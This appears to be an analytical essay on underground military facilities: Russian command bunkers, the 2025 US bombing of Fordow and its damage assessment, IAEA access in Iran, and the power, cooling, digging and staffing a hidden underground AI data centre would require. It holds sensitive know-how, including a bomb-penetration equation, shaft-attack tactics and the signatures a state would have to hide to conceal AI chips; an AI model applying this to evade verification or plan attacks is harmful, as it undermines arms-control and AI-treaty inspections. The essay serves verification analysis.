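Much less is known publicly about Yamantau, a mountain in the southern Urals, than about Kosvinsky, which is covered by its unit's own chronology and articles by Russian officers. Work at Yamantau began in 1978, according to NTI, and led to a diplomatic dispute in the 1990s. In the defence authorisation act for 1998, Congress complained of a Russian "deception and denial policy" about the site, according to Wikipedia's *Mount Yamantau*. American officials had given Russian diplomats tours of Cheyenne Mountain, the US command centre in Colorado, and Congress thought that Russia had not been similarly open. Satellites revealed a large excavation at Yamantau, but the public evidence does not establish whether it is a command post, a shelter or something else.

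### The reports of 2026

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had greatly expanded Kosvinsky. The main evidence, described in Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), came from a public database of Russian military purchases. Danwatch, a Danish outlet, had used automated scripts to copy more than two million documents from the database while the authorities tried to restrict access. The same collection contained blueprints of missile bases near Yasny, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach* (2025).

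Purchases for Kosvinsky from 2018 to 2024 included about 20,000 tonnes of steel and more than 600 km of cable. In 2020 alone, contractors used 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 km apart in a straight line. Satellite images showed large spoil heaps and a new road, but could not have shown the chambers.

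Per Goltermann, a Danish engineering professor, estimated that the concrete would cover at least 150,000 square metres. That is enough to line about 5.4 km of tunnel 6 m wide and 8 m high, which has 28 square metres of wall, floor and roof per metre of length. This is only a rough guide to the complex's size, because some of the concrete may have gone into thicker walls, surface buildings or repairs to old tunnels.

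Danwatch and The Sunday Times described the work as the return of the "Dead Hand", a system for launching a nuclear reply even if an attack has killed Russia's leaders. The Dossier Center, their partner in the investigation, did not describe it that way. Danwatch wrote that analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant. Podvig objected that nobody had ever shut the system down, and the poster shows work continuing from 1982 to the present. His objection is convincing because a sealed bunker with its machinery indoors can look idle for years, and a Russian colonel's statement that the facility went on combat duty in 2023 is equally consistent with a new installation inside an old command post and with a revival.

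Vladimir Putin may have announced the same project. In November of 2020, the year purchases for Kosvinsky began to peak, he said that an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling nuclear forces was nearly complete. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* named Kosvinsky and Yamantau as candidates and noted that he might have meant an upgrade. The documents and Putin's wording, which echoes the poster's, now make Kosvinsky the likelier candidate.

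### What the bunkers were for

In the 1980s the Pentagon interpreted the Soviet bunker programme as preparation for a long nuclear war. The 1988 edition of its report *Soviet Military Power* described 40 years of digging and secret subway lines, and compared the programme's cost and scale to those of Soviet offensive strategic weapons. But when Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, presented the report, he said intelligence agencies were still trying to estimate the cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underground Shelters Built for Soviet Leaders*.

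The best evidence for the Pentagon's interpretation was the number of people the plans covered. The 1983 memorandum counted 179,000 officials, down to the level of city districts, who were to keep order, run transport and electricity, and organise recovery. A state that only wanted to fire back would need a few strong command posts and a reliable transmitter. The memorandum concluded that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, though it also stated that Soviet leaders regarded such a war as a catastrophe to avoid if possible.

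Interviews with former senior Soviet defence officials during the last days of the Soviet Union support the second half of that judgment. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarises them as showing that Soviet leaders recognised nuclear war would be catastrophic and prepared to fight one anyway. The officials may have wanted to seem reasonable to their American interviewers. Even if their accounts are accurate, they show only that the leaders did not expect to win, and a government can still plan for a long war it expects to be ruinous.

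Leaders who survived in their bunkers would also have had little left to govern. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for the US Congress, found that Soviet civil defence could do little to protect the economy. Time reported that when a false air-raid alarm sent crowds running for cover in Perm in 1988, people found many public shelters locked, flooded or full of mosquitoes. The leaders' bunkers may have been in much better condition.

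American officials in the 1990s emphasised survival. In its 1997 report, the CIA inferred from three Russian decrees from 1996 that the Moscow projects were meant to "maintain continuity of leadership during nuclear war". That spring the Pentagon's spokesman, Ken Bacon, said the digging reflected a long-standing emphasis on civil defence (*Russians Still Digging Bunkers*, 1997). Surviving leaders could also negotiate an end to the fighting and order their forces to stop, which nobody else would have the authority to do. There is little direct evidence that Soviet planners built the bunkers for this, and a bunker would need much the same staff and radios for negotiating as for fighting a war.

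Podvig's explanation is assured retaliation, and it fits Kosvinsky best. He writes that since the early 1970s Soviet forces had planned mainly to absorb an attack and then reply:

1. Early-warning sensors detect an attack, and the leadership issues a preliminary command that unlocks the means of sending a launch order.
2. Command centres wait for the order itself.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they can issue the order themselves.
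4. If ordinary links fail, special rockets fly over the country and transmit the order to the surviving missiles. This backup is called Perimeter.

The location of Kosvinsky's antennas, its role as a reserve post for the rocket forces and the officers' articles linking it to Perimeter all support this account. Chekhov and the Moscow bunkers may have had a different purpose, because they were built for the national leadership, which had to run the country as well as its missiles. The competing interpretations may therefore each be correct for different bunkers.

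### Deterrence and its dangers

Even a secret bunker protects its occupants, but a bunker can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. An attacker who believes that one strike on Moscow would leave nobody able to order a reply may be tempted to try it. Knowing that there is a command post under a mountain makes that plan less attractive, even if the post's layout stays secret. Putin's 2020 announcement fits this reasoning. He made it months before the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was due to expire, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

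A shallow bunker is less safe to advertise than a deep one. According to the 1983 memorandum, American weapons could destroy most of the leadership's relocation sites if they could be found, so those sites depended on secrecy. Having more command posts also improves the chance that one survives. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of ten posts, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one survives. Podvig notes that Russia also has airborne command posts, and he considers a survivable command system a normal and essential part of any nuclear force.

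Critics of such bunkers fear that leaders who expect to survive a war will take more risks. The 1983 analysts thought that Soviet confidence in global conflict probably depended heavily on whether the leadership would survive it. But secure leaders also have less reason to launch quickly on a warning that may be false, since they can wait to see whether anything explodes. Both effects are possible, and the bunkers are poor evidence of which would be stronger in a crisis.

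Strong bunkers can also provoke an arms race. Carlucci said in 1988 that the United States was developing weapons to destroy the Soviet bunkers "at a fraction of the cost". The program was known to include a burrowing nuclear missile. An American assessment in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy* found that Soviet planners also gave enemy command posts the highest targeting priority in a regional war. Soviet agents tried to locate the bunkers reserved for American leaders. Killing the other side's leaders would have removed the people most able to stop the war.

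Fear of such a strike encourages states to let machines or junior officers launch the reply. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on Kosvinsky's upgrade, has written that the system can now run in automatic as well as automated mode. Podvig replies that this option existed in the 1980s, although a Soviet document from that time shows the military was not using it. In 2006, Podvig wrote that Perimeter had no automatic response. His two statements are compatible if he meant only the rockets in 2006 and the whole command system in 2026.

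Podvig worries more about the earlier step, when people and computers interpret a warning and issue the preliminary command, than about an officer deep in a mountain who would act only after nuclear explosions. The Soviet rocket forces' command centre once sent the preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error.

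## What stays hidden after a site is found: hardening, bombing and damage assessment

Fordow had been public knowledge for almost sixteen years when American bombers attacked it in June 2025, but outsiders still could not see the halls under the mountain. The thickness of the rock determined how the Americans attacked. Governments then argued for months about what the bombs had done, because satellites could not photograph the damage underground.

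### Rock, concrete and bent tunnels

Cotovio and Lendon report in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* that Fordow's main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 m underground. Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley geophysicist who helped write the National Research Council's 2005 study, says digging deeper costs less than building a weapon that can reach the new depth. If a tunnel descends one metre in every ten, 20 m of extra cover takes another 200 m of tunnel, which a crew advancing 6 m a day would finish in about five weeks.

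A hall also needs openings for people, equipment and air, and these are easier to attack than the rock. A concrete slab over a shaft or portal absorbs the first hit. A bend in the tunnel stops a missile from flying straight in and weakens the shock wave from an explosion at the entrance. CSIS found U-shaped bends at the portals of Pickaxe Mountain. The owner can also fill a portal with earth, which blocks missiles and soldiers but keeps the owner out until crews dig it open.

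### How deep the GBU-57 can go

The GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator, is the largest American conventional penetrating bomb. It weighs about 13.6 tonnes, and only the B-2 stealth bomber carries it in service. Its hard steel case drives into the ground before a delayed fuze sets off the explosive. CSIS puts its reported penetration depth at 60 m. FDD's *Bunker Buster* (2025) puts it at 200 feet (61 m) or more and adds that newer versions may go deeper. By those figures, Fordow's halls were at least 20 m deeper than the bomb could reach.

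Neither figure comes with a description of the ground, which makes an enormous difference. The journalist Geoff Brumfiel calculated the bomb's reach in Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), using an equation from the 2005 study. He got 80 m in silty clay but only 7.9 m in medium-strength rock. A common equation of this kind, from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, is

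depth = 0.000018 × S × N × (mass ÷ cross-section)⁰·⁷ × (speed − 30.5),

in metres, kilograms and seconds. S is a measure of how easily the ground gives way, and N depends on the shape of the bomb's nose. The GBU-57 is about 0.8 m across. At 305 m/s, with S and N both equal to 1, it would go about 6 m deep. S is around 1 for medium-strength rock and roughly ten times higher for soft clay, which accounts for the gap between Brumfiel's two results.

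A bigger bomb is a poor way to close that gap. To go ten times deeper than a GBU-57 into the same rock at the same speed, a bomb of the same width would need about 27 times the mass, or some 365 tonnes. A B-2 carries two GBU-57s, which together weigh 27 tonnes.

Dropping several bombs on one spot works better, because each can fall into the hole the last one made. If six bombs each added 7.9 m, they would reach a depth of about 47 m. They might go further, since cracked rock is weaker, but rubble also refills the hole. Jeanloz adds that fractures can turn a bomb off course and disperse its blast. The shock wave travels deeper than the bomb but fades quickly in rock. A direct attack through the mountain would therefore probably have failed, even with a dozen bombs.

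### The strikes of June 2025

News accounts differ on how many bombs the Americans dropped and which aircraft dropped them. Cook named the B-1, which cannot carry the GBU-57. The morning after the attack, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that seven B-2s had dropped 14 GBU-57s and that a submarine had fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan (*Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, 2025). Olay's account for the Pentagon's news service, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*, gives the same totals. ABC News (2025) reported that 12 of the 14 bombs were dropped on Fordow and the other two on Natanz.

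The bombs and Tomahawks make up a little over half of the roughly 75 guided weapons that Caine counted. Some of the others suppressed Iran's air defences.

At Fordow the Americans aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete in the days before. In DTRA's transcript *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), Caine said that the first bomb at each shaft broke the cap, the next four were to fall down the open shaft and explode inside the complex, and the sixth was a spare. This method avoids having to penetrate the mountain. Even a 1 MW site needs a 2.6 m shaft for cooling, which is three times as wide as the bomb.

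The planners knew where the shafts were because someone had photographed the site during construction. Caine showed reporters an image, which the transcript dates to June 2008, of a main exhaust shaft with a smaller one on either side. Iran later camouflaged the opening. From 2009 an officer from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that specialises in buried targets, studied Fordow's rock, excavated material, wiring and air system. A colleague soon joined him, and they continued for more than 15 years. Israel also had detailed blueprints of Fordow from Iran's nuclear archive. According to CSIS, the precision of the attack suggests that the attackers had such drawings.

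Planners would have found it hard to set the fuzes without knowing the layout. A bomb moving at 305 m/s crosses a hall 10 m high in about 33 milliseconds, so an error of 10 m in the assumed depth could make it explode in solid rock. Caine said planners set each bomb's fuze individually. The Pentagon has been developing a "smart fuze" so that it depends less on such knowledge. According to *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the fuze should raise the chance of destroying buried targets when intelligence about them is uncertain. The Air Force and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had cut one part of the test programme by about half.

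### Lorries at the entrances

On 19 June, three days before the strike, a commercial satellite photographed 16 lorries on the road to Fordow's tunnel entrance. A day later most had moved about a kilometre away, and there were more lorries and several bulldozers near the entrance. TWZ's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) argues that Iran was filling the portals to keep out an Israeli ground raid, rather than evacuating uranium or centrifuges as many people thought. Most of the vehicles were dump trucks, an unlikely choice for moving delicate machines, and images taken after the strike showed the entrances packed with earth.

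The evidence that Iran sealed the site is strong, but it does not rule out an evacuation. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, its material closest to weapons grade. As uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, this weighs about 650 kg, and a few ordinary lorries could carry it in its containers. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis judged that the lorries at the site had certainly come to cover the entrances and had possibly also removed equipment.

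An Airbus satellite recorded similar work at Isfahan on 20 June. Caine described the Tomahawks' targets there as "key surface infrastructure", while CSIS says that several missiles struck the tunnel entrances. Both may be right, since a tunnel entrance could count as surface infrastructure. Lewis doubted that hitting the entrances mattered, because they were already full of earth and firing a cruise missile at them was "a lot like pounding sand".

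### The argument about damage

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. In a preliminary assessment that the press obtained within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the bombs had done limited damage to Fordow's centrifuges and had delayed Iran's programme by "a few months" at most. The White House rejected the assessment, but Trump then called the intelligence inconclusive and said the damage could have been very severe. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said Iran would have to rebuild all three sites entirely, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025).

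Caine was more careful. At first he reported "extremely severe damage" at all three sites and said the final assessment would take time. Four days later he explained that the armed forces leave damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. He said the military knew, partly from pilots who saw the flashes, that the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded. His account of the damage inside the halls relied on modelling and hundreds of test shots. Even a very good model can be wrong about a particular tunnel, especially if the owner has added a wall or a blast door since outsiders last saw the plans.

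Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in remarks that The American Presidency Project reproduces that the effect of the bombs was "buried under a mountain of rubble in Iran". That is also why neither side could prove its case. Images could settle some parts of the argument and not others:

| Question | What satellite images showed | Did they settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bombs hit the intended places at Fordow? | Six craters at the ventilation system | Yes |
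| Did Iran fill the entrances before the attack? | Lorries and bulldozers before it, earth in the portals after it | Almost certainly |
| Did the centrifuges survive? | Nothing inside the halls | No |
| Did the Isfahan tunnels survive? | Blocked entrances and, months later, regular traffic | Only in part |
| Where is the enriched uranium? | Vehicles, but not their loads | No |

The public evidence suggests that the centrifuges were severely damaged. They spin so fast that shaking or a sudden power cut can wreck them, so a blast could ruin a whole hall without bringing down the roof. If even one bomb exploded inside the halls, few machines nearby are likely to have survived. By November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described the enrichment plants Iran had been operating as destroyed or badly damaged.

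Gabbard's claim is harder to defend for Isfahan, where the tunnels appear to have escaped destruction, according to ThePrint. The leaked estimate is also hard to judge, because it concerned how quickly Iran could rebuild and did not predict that Iran would try. There is no public evidence that Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow or Natanz within a few months, but it may have held back for fear of another attack.

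### The uranium at Isfahan

Iran had about ten times as much highly enriched uranium as the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. Before the strikes, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Fordow could turn Iran's stock into 233 kg of weapons-grade uranium in three weeks. If the uranium survived, a small hidden plant could also enrich it to weapons grade, but more slowly.

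Much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably in the Isfahan tunnels. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) says that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent there. The agency had seen regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, and on 6 February it asked Iran to let it check the stock. Iran replied that normal inspections were "untenable" in the circumstances. The vehicles could have been there for repairs, to guard the site or to remove uranium. The agency wrote that it could not confirm the purpose of similar activity at Natanz and Fordow without access.

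Filling the tunnel entrances with earth should have made the uranium easier to monitor, because anyone who wanted it would have to dig it out, and satellites can detect digging. But this holds only if every entrance is known and the uranium was inside when crews sealed the tunnels. Inspectors could check both by weighing the containers and sampling their contents.

The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, whether it holds uranium or whether it has ever run. Iran declared the plant to the agency on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when Israel began bombing. Diplomats believe that the plant is in the tunnels. In February 2026 Iran said that it had been attacked, which nobody can verify without knowing where it is. The agency offered to begin by examining the plant's design at an office in Tehran instead of at the site.

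### War again in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the day after the date of the IAEA's report. The United States called its campaign Operation Epic Fury, according to Small Wars Journal's *Secretary of War and CJCS, Air Force Gen. Dan Caine* (2026). The IAEA stopped its inspections and tracked the damage with commercial satellite images.

The images revealed more about targets above ground than about those below it. Iran reported an attack on a heavy-water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and two days later the IAEA could see that the damage was severe. At Natanz it saw damaged entrance buildings on 3 March but could not judge the condition of the halls below. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, states that the agency cannot provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts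 of Iran's enriched uranium.

On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". CSIS found that construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued at a high rate during the period it covered. Whether this broke the agreement depends on what the tunnels are for, which satellite images of the construction could not establish. Iran says no nuclear activity is taking place there, and if that is true, laying concrete at the portals would not obviously change its nuclear programme. The same work would be a breach if Iran was preparing an enrichment hall.

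The truce did not hold. On 21 July Trump said American forces would soon hit the area around Pickaxe Mountain, and Iran threatened to widen the war if they attacked its nuclear sites. By late November the fighting had been comparatively quiet for months, but no peace deal had ended it.

Inspectors still had almost no access. Before the February attacks, Iran had let them into most of the facilities that the 2025 strikes had missed. Afterwards they could visit only the Bushehr power plant, the one site they inspected in the quarter before the IAEA board met on 19 November. At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's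 worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had not verified Iran's stock for about 17 months.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Neither campaign struck Pickaxe Mountain. Trump said on 2 November that an attack on it could be over "in an hour", according to *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). On 26 November he said the United States would "definitely" hit the site if it did anything.

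Bombers attacking Pickaxe Mountain would have much less information than they had at Fordow. *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US* (Babayani, 2026) notes that the site's depth, layout and critical equipment have never become public. Lewis estimated its floor space at 10,000 square metres or more. Analysts have found one probable ventilation shaft, but CSIS could not tell whether it leads straight to the halls, and Iran has had time to learn from Fordow. American agencies may know far more than they publish, though when reporters asked Trump in July whether Iran had moved centrifuges there, he said that it "may have" but that "we don't have it on record".

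CSIS suggests that the Pentagon might instead collapse the entrances with cruise missiles. CSIS says American forces did this at Isfahan. Attackers need to know much less about the interior to do this, and it conserves GBU-57 bombs, of which the United States has few. Albright argued before the strikes on Fordow that destroying the tunnels and the power supply could stop a plant for months. But centrifuges or uranium inside could survive until crews dug them out, and the attackers would know no more about the contents than before.

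Information that lets an inspector confirm what a site is for can also help a bomber choose where to aim, so Iran has a plausible reason to keep inspectors away while it expects more attacks. In November it cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The argument is stronger for Pickaxe Mountain, where an inspector's floor plan might be the best one in existence, than for Fordow, where the attackers already had years of surveillance and probably the blueprints.

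The IAEA has offered to discuss procedures that take account of Iran's security, but it insists that Iran cannot make inspections conditional on an end to threats. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images were not enough to establish what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that inspectors should go and see, but his government has never let them into the site.

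## What an AI data centre would need underground

If Iran puts several thousand centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, they will probably draw about a megawatt of electricity. The largest AI data centre can draw more than a thousand times as much. Its chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which a buried site would have to send to the surface.

Agreements to limit AI development would depend on inspectors knowing where large numbers of AI chips are, and a state that wanted to cheat might hide some of them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged that a state would be more likely to do this underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed. Their test case is a cluster of 100,000 linked Nvidia H100 chips. The chips would draw about 70 MW, and the rest of the servers and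 the network would bring the total to about 150 MW.

Cooling and other equipment would add 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres. But average consumption is typically only 60 to 80 percent of capacity. These corrections roughly cancel, so 150 MW is a reasonable estimate of the heat.

### Compared with a centrifuge plant

*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) describes a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's P-2 design, enough to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. The plant would draw about 200 kW and cover about 500 square metres. The AI cluster would draw 750 times as much power.

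Habib's figure of 200 W per machine also gives rough loads for the Iranian plants. Iran designed Fordow for up to 2,976 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch, and planned more than 50,000 for the underground halls at Natanz. Iran's first centrifuges were a different model from the P-2, so the true loads may differ by a factor of two or more.

| Site | Electrical load | The AI cluster draws |
|---|---|---|
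| Small centrifuge plant, 1,000 machines | 0.2 MW | 750 times as much |
| Fordow, as designed | about 0.6 MW | 250 times as much |
| All known North Korean centrifuge plants | about 2.5 MW | 60 times as much |
| Natanz underground halls, as planned | about 10 MW | 15 times as much |

The difference in floor space is much smaller. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a 10 MW data centre takes up roughly 2,000 square metres. At that density, a 150 MW cluster would need 30,000 square metres, about half the area of the two halls at Natanz. States have often dug rooms this large, but few have had to remove so much heat from them.

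### Removing the heat

Each megawatt takes about 55 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15 degrees, so 150 MW takes about 8,300. The tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain have a cross-section of about 48 square metres. At 10 m/s, the exhaust would fill

8,300 ÷ (10 × 48) ≈ 17 tunnels of that size.

The site would need about as many tunnels again to bring in fresh air. Letting the air warm by 30 degrees would halve both numbers, but even then the tunnels would outnumber the portals at any site in Iran that analysts have described in detail.

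The surrounding rock would absorb little of the data centre's heat. Halls 20 m wide and 8 m high with 30,000 square metres of floor have about 84,000 square metres of floor, wall and roof. After a year, even 100,000 square metres of rock 20 degrees cooler than the room would be absorbing only about 0.55 MW, or 0.4 percent of the load. Heat spreading sideways might double that. If the cooling stopped while the chips kept running, the surface of the rock would warm by 20 degrees in about 17 minutes. A reservoir of 10,000 cubic metres, enough to cool a 1 MW site for 19 days, would cool this one for about three hours.

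Water can carry the heat through much smaller openings. Evaporating it in cooling towers would use about 5,300 cubic metres a day, more than 170 tanker loads, so the site would need a pipeline, a river or a set of wells. When Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, was choosing a site for the Mayak plutonium complex, he recommended a lake because steam from cooling towers would "compromise the concealment". *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled* (Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues, 2016) quotes his letter.

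A site beside a river or the sea could pump water through once and return it. If the water warmed by 10 degrees, the site would need 3.6 cubic metres a second, six times as much as a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A pipe about 1.5 m across could carry it. The intake, the pumping station and its power line would be easier to find than the pipe.

The warm water might not show up in a satellite image. Teague and colleagues calculated that a current of about 0.17 m/s would keep the surface warming from a 200 MW seabed cluster below 0.3°C, and most open coastal water moves faster. Their cluster releases its heat over an area at least 100 m wide, whereas a single pipe would leave a warmer patch near its outlet. Satellites have tracked the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km, but that station had a capacity of 5,900 MW.

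Groundwater is a less practical way to remove this much heat. Kim and colleagues studied a hypothetical small reactor that draws cold water from one well and returns it hot through another. Removing 30 MW of heat takes 8,900 cubic metres of water a day if the water warms by 70 degrees, and 62,000 if it warms by 10. In a typical aquifer, the wells have to be about 6.5 km apart even at the lower flow, or the hot water eventually reaches the intake. The distance grows in proportion to the flow, so 150 MW would need a separation of about 33 km. Data centres cannot heat their water to the 90°C in that example, so they would need more flow and a greater distance.

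For a small site, however, the method is plausible, and the wellheads might be the only visible part. Other possible signs are warmer ground, slight rising or sinking of the surface, small earthquakes and changes in groundwater chemistry. Kim and colleagues warn that these may be faint and appear long after the reactor starts.

### Large heat sources that are already underground

The Soviet Union buried much larger heat sources than the AI cluster. Its three plutonium reactors at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia lie 250 to 300 m underground, according to Bellona (2001), an environmental group. The first started in 1958, and water from the Yenisei River cooled all three. Russia's Siberian plutonium reactors had a licensed power of 1,600 MW each, according to *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium*, so one reactor gave off more than ten times as much heat as the AI cluster would.

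Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that about 27,000 prisoners worked on the underground reactors and that the crews removed several million cubic metres of rock. The project also needed a city, which still had 90,000 people in 2001. American photo-interpreters compiled an inventory of the complex's buildings, and a CIA report describes a residential and industrial area that ran for about 16 km along the river's eastern side. Depth protected the reactors but did not hide the surface facilities that supported them. An AI cluster would need far fewer people and, unlike the reactors, would not leave radioactive material in a river.

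Companies already run data centres underground and advertise the fact. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine beside a Norwegian fjord and uses cold fjord water for cooling. Its operator has advertised a potential capacity of about 200 MW, which would be enough for the 100,000-chip cluster, but the installed capacity may be lower. The mine houses Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, which includes several hundred Nvidia AI chips. In 2008, the internet provider Bahnhof opened a much smaller data centre, with about 1.5 MW of cooling, in Pionen, a former civil-defence bunker under about 30 m of granite in Stockholm.

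Both operators started with existing caverns, and Lefdal's is also next to a cold fjord. Neither operator had any reason to hide its power lines or cooling equipment, so the sites are evidence that an underground data centre can work but not that one could stay secret.

### Electricity

An ordinary high-voltage line can carry 150 MW, which at 220,000 volts is a current of about 400 amperes. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists features that analysts can recognise at sites of 50 to 100 MW or more in images with a resolution of 50 cm or better, such as transformers, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with large round fans. Some owners in hot, dry countries put the substation indoors, so a site with no visible transformers may still use a lot of power.

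Generating electricity on site would remove the power line but produce more heat. Diesel generators would burn about 900,000 litres of fuel a day, or 30 tanker loads, and raise the site's total heat from 150 MW to about 375 MW. Gas turbines, which according to the study are a common main supply at large data centres, would replace the tankers with a pipeline but would still produce hot exhaust.

### Digging the halls

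With a ceiling height of 8 m, 30,000 square metres of floor would take

30,000 × 8 = 240,000 cubic metres of rock,

the same as five kilometres of tunnel at Pickaxe Mountain. With a swell factor of 1.5, that becomes 360,000 cubic metres of spoil, or 30,000 truckloads. Spread 10 m thick, it would cover about five football pitches. The total is only a third of what Iran must have dug out at Natanz if the pits there were 10 m deep, and well below the 400,000 cubic metres that South Korean reports attributed to Kumchang-ri.

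Real data centres may need more room. One building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about 45,000 square metres, and the plans show eight, according to Epoch AI. The site's current computing capacity is 824 MW, which works out to about 4,400 square metres per 10 MW if all eight buildings are in use, and less if only some are. The higher figure is more than twice Koopmanschap and Barten's and would raise the volume of the halls to about 520,000 cubic metres.

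The buildings at Abilene cover only about a tenth of the campus. Much of the rest holds power and cooling equipment. A builder would have to dig more to bury this equipment or leave it in view. Thirty-four air tunnels, each 200 m long, would also add about 326,000 cubic metres of excavated rock, more than the basic estimate for the halls.

The network also restricts the layout. Teague and colleagues note that copper cables between racks work up to about 3 m and that the next layer of optical cables reaches roughly 50 m. Longer links exist but need different equipment. These limits favour a few wide halls close together over several kilometres of narrow tunnel, but wide halls are harder to dig and support.

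Time may be a bigger obstacle than volume. Abilene needed a few thousand construction workers and about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Crews at Pickaxe Mountain have been working for six years and have not finished. New generations of AI chips come out every 12 to 18 months, so four to six would come out during a six-year build, and each could need different power and cooling. Starting with an existing mine or cavern would save much of that time, as it did at Lefdal.

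### Repairs and deliveries

Large training runs break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day.

That number overstates the need for people. Meta reported that only three of the interruptions needed significant manual intervention and that software handled the rest. Software can restart the work on healthy machines, but a technician still has to fix or replace whatever failed. Teague and colleagues describe common repairs as hands-on jobs, such as unplugging and reconnecting optical parts or cleaning dust from fibres. They consider the need for such repairs the main obstacle to training large models on the seabed, and they think a mine would be much easier to maintain.

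If every interruption led to one repair and a technician could do five repairs in a shift, the cluster would need about ten technicians on duty each day. Even if guards, electricians and cooling engineers brought the total to 200, the staff would need only about two cubic metres of fresh air a second and a modest car park. An underground headquarters of the same size could easily have more staff.

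Spare parts would create little traffic. Microsoft's Project Natick, a test of a sealed data centre off Orkney, lost fewer than 1 percent of its servers in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, which implies losses of up to 8 percent on land. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s in about 12,500 servers would replace up to about ten servers a week. AI servers probably fail more often than the ordinary ones in that test, but one or two lorries a week could carry several times as many replacements.

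The first delivery of servers would also be small. If a lorry carries 40 servers, all 12,500 would arrive in just over 300 loads, about 1 percent of the number needed to remove the spoil. Replacing every server a few years later would take about the same number of loads. Anyone watching the road for chips would have to find those few hundred lorries among thousands carrying rock, concrete and cooling equipment.

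### Smaller sites

Most of these quantities shrink in proportion to the power:

| | 150 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 100,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 700 to 1,000 |
| Air, if it warms by 15°C | 8,300 m³/s | 550 m³/s | 55 m³/s |
| Area of exhaust openings at 10 m/s | 830 m² | 55 m² | 5.5 m² |
| Water evaporated in cooling towers | 5,300 m³ a day | 350 m³ a day | 35 m³ a day |
| River water, if it warms by 10°C | 3,600 litres/s | 240 litres/s | 24 litres/s |
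| Rock from the halls | 240,000 m³ | 16,000 m³ | 1,600 m³ |
| Truckloads of spoil | 30,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Diesel tankers, if the site makes its own power | 30 a day | 2 a day | 1 every five days |
| Interruptions during training | 47 a day | 3 to 5 a day | 1 every two or three days |

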